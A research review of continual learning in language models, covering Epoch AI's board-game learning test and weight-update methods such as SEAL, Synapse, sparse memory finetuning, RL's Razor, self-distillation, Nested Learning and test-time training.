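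GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret. Epoch AI reported in October that Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had also used it, but no earlier model had made full use of it. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning the game was meant to test. Finding such a trick through practice would be learning, but a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra found it that way or worked it out from the card list at the start. Epoch AI says that even without the card, frontier models now do better on average than the median person and occasionally match the best.

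Comparing how fast people and models learn is harder. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, of whom 13 finished, and paid them for up to 60 hours each. A person can play a game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI measured their learning by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two. The participants knew the early games didn't count, which could have exaggerated their improvement, although recordings showed them trying hard from the start.

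The models might also learn more with a better harness. In an outside audit in July, Generality Labs found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do these things unprompted. That is reasonable for predicting how an ordinary product will behave, but the scores are therefore not an upper limit on what models can learn from notes. The results also predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

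### Douglas's forecast for 2026

By the end of November, with one month left, Douglas's prediction had not come true in any ordinary sense. In August, Pathways AI described continual learning as still entirely a matter of text files and the software that puts them into the context. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test built around realistic office work with people, found that continual learning remained a key challenge for current agents. Douglas did not define "satisfying", so someone satisfied by modest improvement over ten attempts at a game might say the prediction had come true.

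Amodei's more cautious remark has held up better. In the board game, the benefit from practice rose from nothing to several objectives within about three months, through notes and summaries alone. But this game, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, has fixed rules, and most jobs are harder to learn from.

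## Methods that update the weights after training

Information stored in the weights takes up no room in the context window, and the harness doesn't have to retrieve it, but adding it risks catastrophic forgetting. Since 2025, researchers have tried to reduce that risk by adjusting the training text, how many weights an update changes, how much the model's behaviour changes, or how often parts of the network are updated.

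A model that learned on the job by itself would need to do more than forget less. It would also have to choose what to learn, judge whether an update had helped, and keep all this up for months at the size of a frontier model. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sets out similar requirements, under which a general intelligence should renew its knowledge, build up skills, adjust to feedback and carry memories from one task to the next.

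Two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning come up in these experiments. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each large matrix of weights W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + B · A

B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A with an inner dimension of 32 together contain about 262,000.

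### Better training text

Training a model to predict the words of a document may do little to help it answer questions about that document. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions about short passages it could not see, and it got 32.7% right. After it had trained on the relevant passage, it got 33.5% right.

Their method, SEAL, has the model write its own study material, called a self-edit. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, a useful self-edit might add that work began in 1924. A copy of the model trains with LoRA on the passage and the self-edit, then answers questions without seeing either. SEAL tries five self-edits per passage and trains the original model to write self-edits more like the best one. The table shows accuracy after two rounds, each with 50 passages.

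| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A small model thus learned to write study material about as useful to itself as a much larger model's. Part of the gain did not require SEAL training. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite each passage in several ways before SEAL training, it reached 49.4%. Training then raised that to 55.6%, so the model still missed more than four in ten questions about a passage it had just studied.

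A model updated with SEAL also gradually forgets earlier material. Over a series of eight updates, its accuracy on the earlier passages declined but did not collapse. The reward did not include retention of old knowledge, so training did not favor self-edits that preserved it. The method is also slow, because scoring each self-edit requires training and testing a copy of the model. That takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of 750 trials took about six hours on two high-end processors.

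People, not the model, write the questions that determine what counts as having learned a passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. A model that misread the passage would probably write questions that reward the misreading.

Georgia Tech's Synapse uses a stronger model to do the writing and tests the result on invented news. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) wanted facts that no model could have seen in pretraining. Their test, ParallelEvents, describes plausible events between 2030 and 2035, such as Typhoon Kael striking Japan and causing floods in Okinawa. Earlier tests often used false claims, such as that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, which conflict with much else that a model knows, including which countries play in the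 European football championship.

In Synapse, GPT-4.1 writes news articles of about 1,000 words on each event, and the smaller model trains on them. GPT-4.1 also writes questions, each with a good and a bad answer. The good answer gives the reasoning that leads to the fact, while the bad one is out of date, made up or an unnecessary refusal. If a question can't be answered from the articles, the good answer is a refusal. The smaller model then trains to prefer the good answers, with an equal number of general examples mixed in to protect its old abilities.

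After learning 542 facts through Synapse, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) answered 74% of the questions correctly, Olmo 3 (7 billion) 65% and Gemma 3 (4 billion) 79%. The best methods that put the facts in the prompt scored 63%, 58% and 54%, respectively. Synapse's advantage came from questions about consequences or about several linked facts. But the prompted models declined to answer 44% of the questions about consequences, and Synapse trains models not to decline unnecessarily. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from declining less often.

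The prompt worked better for single facts. Nearly two-thirds of the cases where it beat Synapse involved a number, such as a typhoon's wind speed. These errors disappeared when the researchers also gave the Synapse models ten retrieved facts. Weights and notes therefore seem to suit different kinds of knowledge, and a good system might use both.

The general examples reduced the forgetting. Olmo's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.9% to 35.5% when it trained on the events alone, but only to 37.4% when it also trained on the general examples. The effect was much larger in a separate test, in which Llama learned 100 false facts. Training on those alone cut its accuracy on related but unchanged facts from 54% to 10%, and adding examples of unchanged facts brought it back to 52%. This method is replay with synthetic text in place of stored data, and it mainly protects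 the knowledge the developer thought to include.

Synapse also inserted all its facts in a single update, so the experiments don't show the effect of repeated updates. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledge that they worked in a controlled setting and have not yet tried using Synapse to absorb real news continuously.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Another way to limit forgetting is to find weights that the old knowledge hardly uses. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) worked with a model of 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of a million slots replaced one of the ordinary layers. Each slot is a trainable list of numbers. For each token, the network picks only a small number of slots, by a process similar to attention.

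Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore score each slot i by how specific it is to the new text:

score(i) = (cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ) · log( (N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1) )

Here cᵢ is how often the new text used slot i, and the sum covers all the slots. N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 here), and nᵢ is how many of them used the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the activity on a new fact. If ordinary text used the first in 999 batches and the second in nine, their scores are about 0.00001 and 0.046. The method trains the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. For single facts, training 500 of the million slots was enough.

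The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. With the sparse method, its score on questions about other facts fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning, and it learned at least as many of the new facts. The researchers used a different optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) for the sparse method, but the model also forgot less with that method when all three used the same optimiser. In a second test, with 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, the model learned about equally well with all three methods and again forgot much less with the sparse one.

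This is a large improvement, and unlike many older methods, this one doesn't need the boundaries between tasks to be marked. But the tests covered only factual recall. A fact may fit into a few slots, while a better sense of what makes a good podcast clip may depend on weights throughout the network. The original method also requires a model built with such a memory. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to models that have already finished pretraining and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

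### Staying close to the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning preserves a model's old abilities better than training on examples does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions, some with reinforcement learning and some with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written examples. Among versions equally good at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the others lost much more.

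The explanation they propose concerns how far the model's answers move. A standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

where p(y) is the probability of answer y before training and q(y) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. The model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own attempts and rewards both acceptable answers, so in the ideal case their shares become 86% and 14%. The divergence is then log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If the model instead imitates an expert who always gives the second answer, that answer's share becomes 100% and the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both versions are now always right, but the second has moved more than six times as far.

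In a small network for recognising pictures, the divergence on the new task predicted 93% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% with p and q swapped. (In the language models, the swapped version predicted 71%.) Changes in the weights predicted much less. Even a measure that counted changes to important weights more heavily, as in elastic weight consolidation, predicted only 58%.

In a further test, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the small network's existing answers. When trained to imitate those labels, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to help because it starts from what the model already tends to say, and other methods could do the same.

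These results are compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a model trained on hard mathematics forgot how to solve easy problems, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured abilities far from the new task, such as common sense. They also say that nobody knows whether the pattern holds at frontier scale, or why a larger divergence does more damage.

Many jobs have good examples of the work but no reward that reinforcement learning could use. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning to produce the training signal instead. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a question together with an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, is given only the question and writes its own answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Eventually the student can match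 the teacher without being given the expert's answer, because its weights now hold what the teacher gets from the context window.

The teacher is useful because an example changes its behaviour only as much as necessary. On requests to use software tools, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model chose correctly 42% of the time without an example and every time with the matching one. With the example, its divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

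To test new knowledge, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never seen. The indirect questions did not mention the disasters. One, for example, asked which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
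| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as putting the right article in the prompt, and a real retrieval system can't guarantee finding that article. But when the teacher saw only the article, without worked answers, the score for complete answers dropped from 89% to 75%.

The same approach let one model learn tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in turn without losing the earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill faded as soon as training on the next one began. The sequence covered only three skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that some loss of older abilities remains. The method also takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

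Self-distillation may suit frontier models better than small ones. With 3 billion weights, the model was too poor a teacher and did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. Three sizes from one family are not much to extrapolate from, but the trend has a plausible explanation, since larger models make better use of examples. The researchers have yet to extend the method to flawed examples or ordinary conversations with users, which would make up most of the data a model receives in use.

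### Learning at several speeds, or during use

All these methods still train the model separately from its use. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) want to remove that separation. They point out that a standard language model works at two extreme speeds. Its attention layers respond to every new token, while the layers that store most of its long-term knowledge never change after training.

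They propose a range of update speeds in between. For illustration, one block of the network might update every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand and a third every million. The fast block would learn a new colleague's preferences within a conversation but soon overwrite them, while the slow block would change only in response to patterns that kept recurring. Because the blocks pass knowledge to one another, the network can partly recover what one block has lost. The idea resembles the theory of complementary learning systems, but with many speeds instead of two.

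The researchers combined this memory with a component that learns its own updating rule, and called the result Hope. They tested it on learning a new language, new categories and the contents of new documents, among other tasks. They describe the results as promising and their designs as proofs of concept. Updating blocks at different speeds doesn't determine what deserves to be remembered, so a false claim that many users repeated could presumably reach the slow blocks too.

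Test-time training is a more modest way to learn during use. The model adjusts its weights to suit the current problem, answers, and normally discards the adjustment. For an ARC puzzle, for instance, a program can rotate, flip and resize the example grids to produce more examples of the same rule, then train the model on them before it attempts the puzzle.

Zweiger and colleagues tried test-time training on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. With only examples in its prompt, the model solved none of eight puzzles. With the best test-time training settings people had found, it solved all eight, but the researchers had selected puzzles that could be solved this way. SEAL, which had the model choose its own settings, succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the model was trained to choose them. So temporary changes to the weights can succeed where examples in the prompt did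 not, at least in a very small model. Because the changes are discarded after each puzzle, they can't cause lasting forgetting, but nothing the model learned carries over to the next puzzle either. Hou and colleagues treat persistence as the key distinction between a system that develops after release and one that only does more work on a single question.

### How close these methods come to autonomous learning

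The table compares the methods with what a model would need in order to learn unaided.

| Method | Chooses what to learn | Judges whether it helped | Keeps old skills | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Partly: writes the material, but people pick the passages | Only with questions that people supply | Partly: gradual loss | 8 updates |
| Synapse | No | No | Mostly, with general examples mixed in | 1,536 facts in one update |
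| Sparse memory finetuning | No: selects slots, not lessons | No | Mostly | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages in sequence |
| Online reinforcement learning | No | Yes, where a program can check the result | Nearly all | One task |
| Self-distillation | No | No: trusts the expert's example | Mostly | 3 skills in sequence |
| Nested Learning | No: learns from whatever arrives | No | Designed to, with partial recovery | Several separate tests |
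| Test-time training | No | No | Yes, by discarding the change | One problem |

Progress has been greatest on keeping old skills, but the researchers did not all measure this in the same way, and a drop in a score can mean different things. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that some apparent forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer tends to use it for the task.

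Researchers have given much less attention to choosing what a model should learn. In each experiment, people had already decided that the material was true and worth learning. Workplace feedback mixes lasting preferences with passing moods and mistakes, and a model that learned from all of it would get worse. Several of the methods could be combined, for example by having a model write its own study material and store it in a few memory slots, but someone would still need to choose what it learns.

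All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. The language models in SEAL, Synapse, sparse memory finetuning and the two studies by Shenfeld and colleagues had between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. Hou and colleagues describe a simpler method that kept forgetting close to negligible in a model with 10 billion weights. It resumes pretraining on new text, raises the learning rate again and mixes in a little of the old text. They also cite a study in which forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. Self-distillation improved with size over a similar range, so whether larger models make forgetting harder or easier to prevent may depend on the method.

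In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues wrote that AI systems in use did not update their weights to gain skills or knowledge. Developers do revise released models, but they issue the changes as new versions, which they can test before anyone uses them. This testing matters for safety as well as accuracy. Hou and colleagues report that, in tests with a benchmark called TRACE, training a model on one new task after another weakened both its safety training and its general ability.
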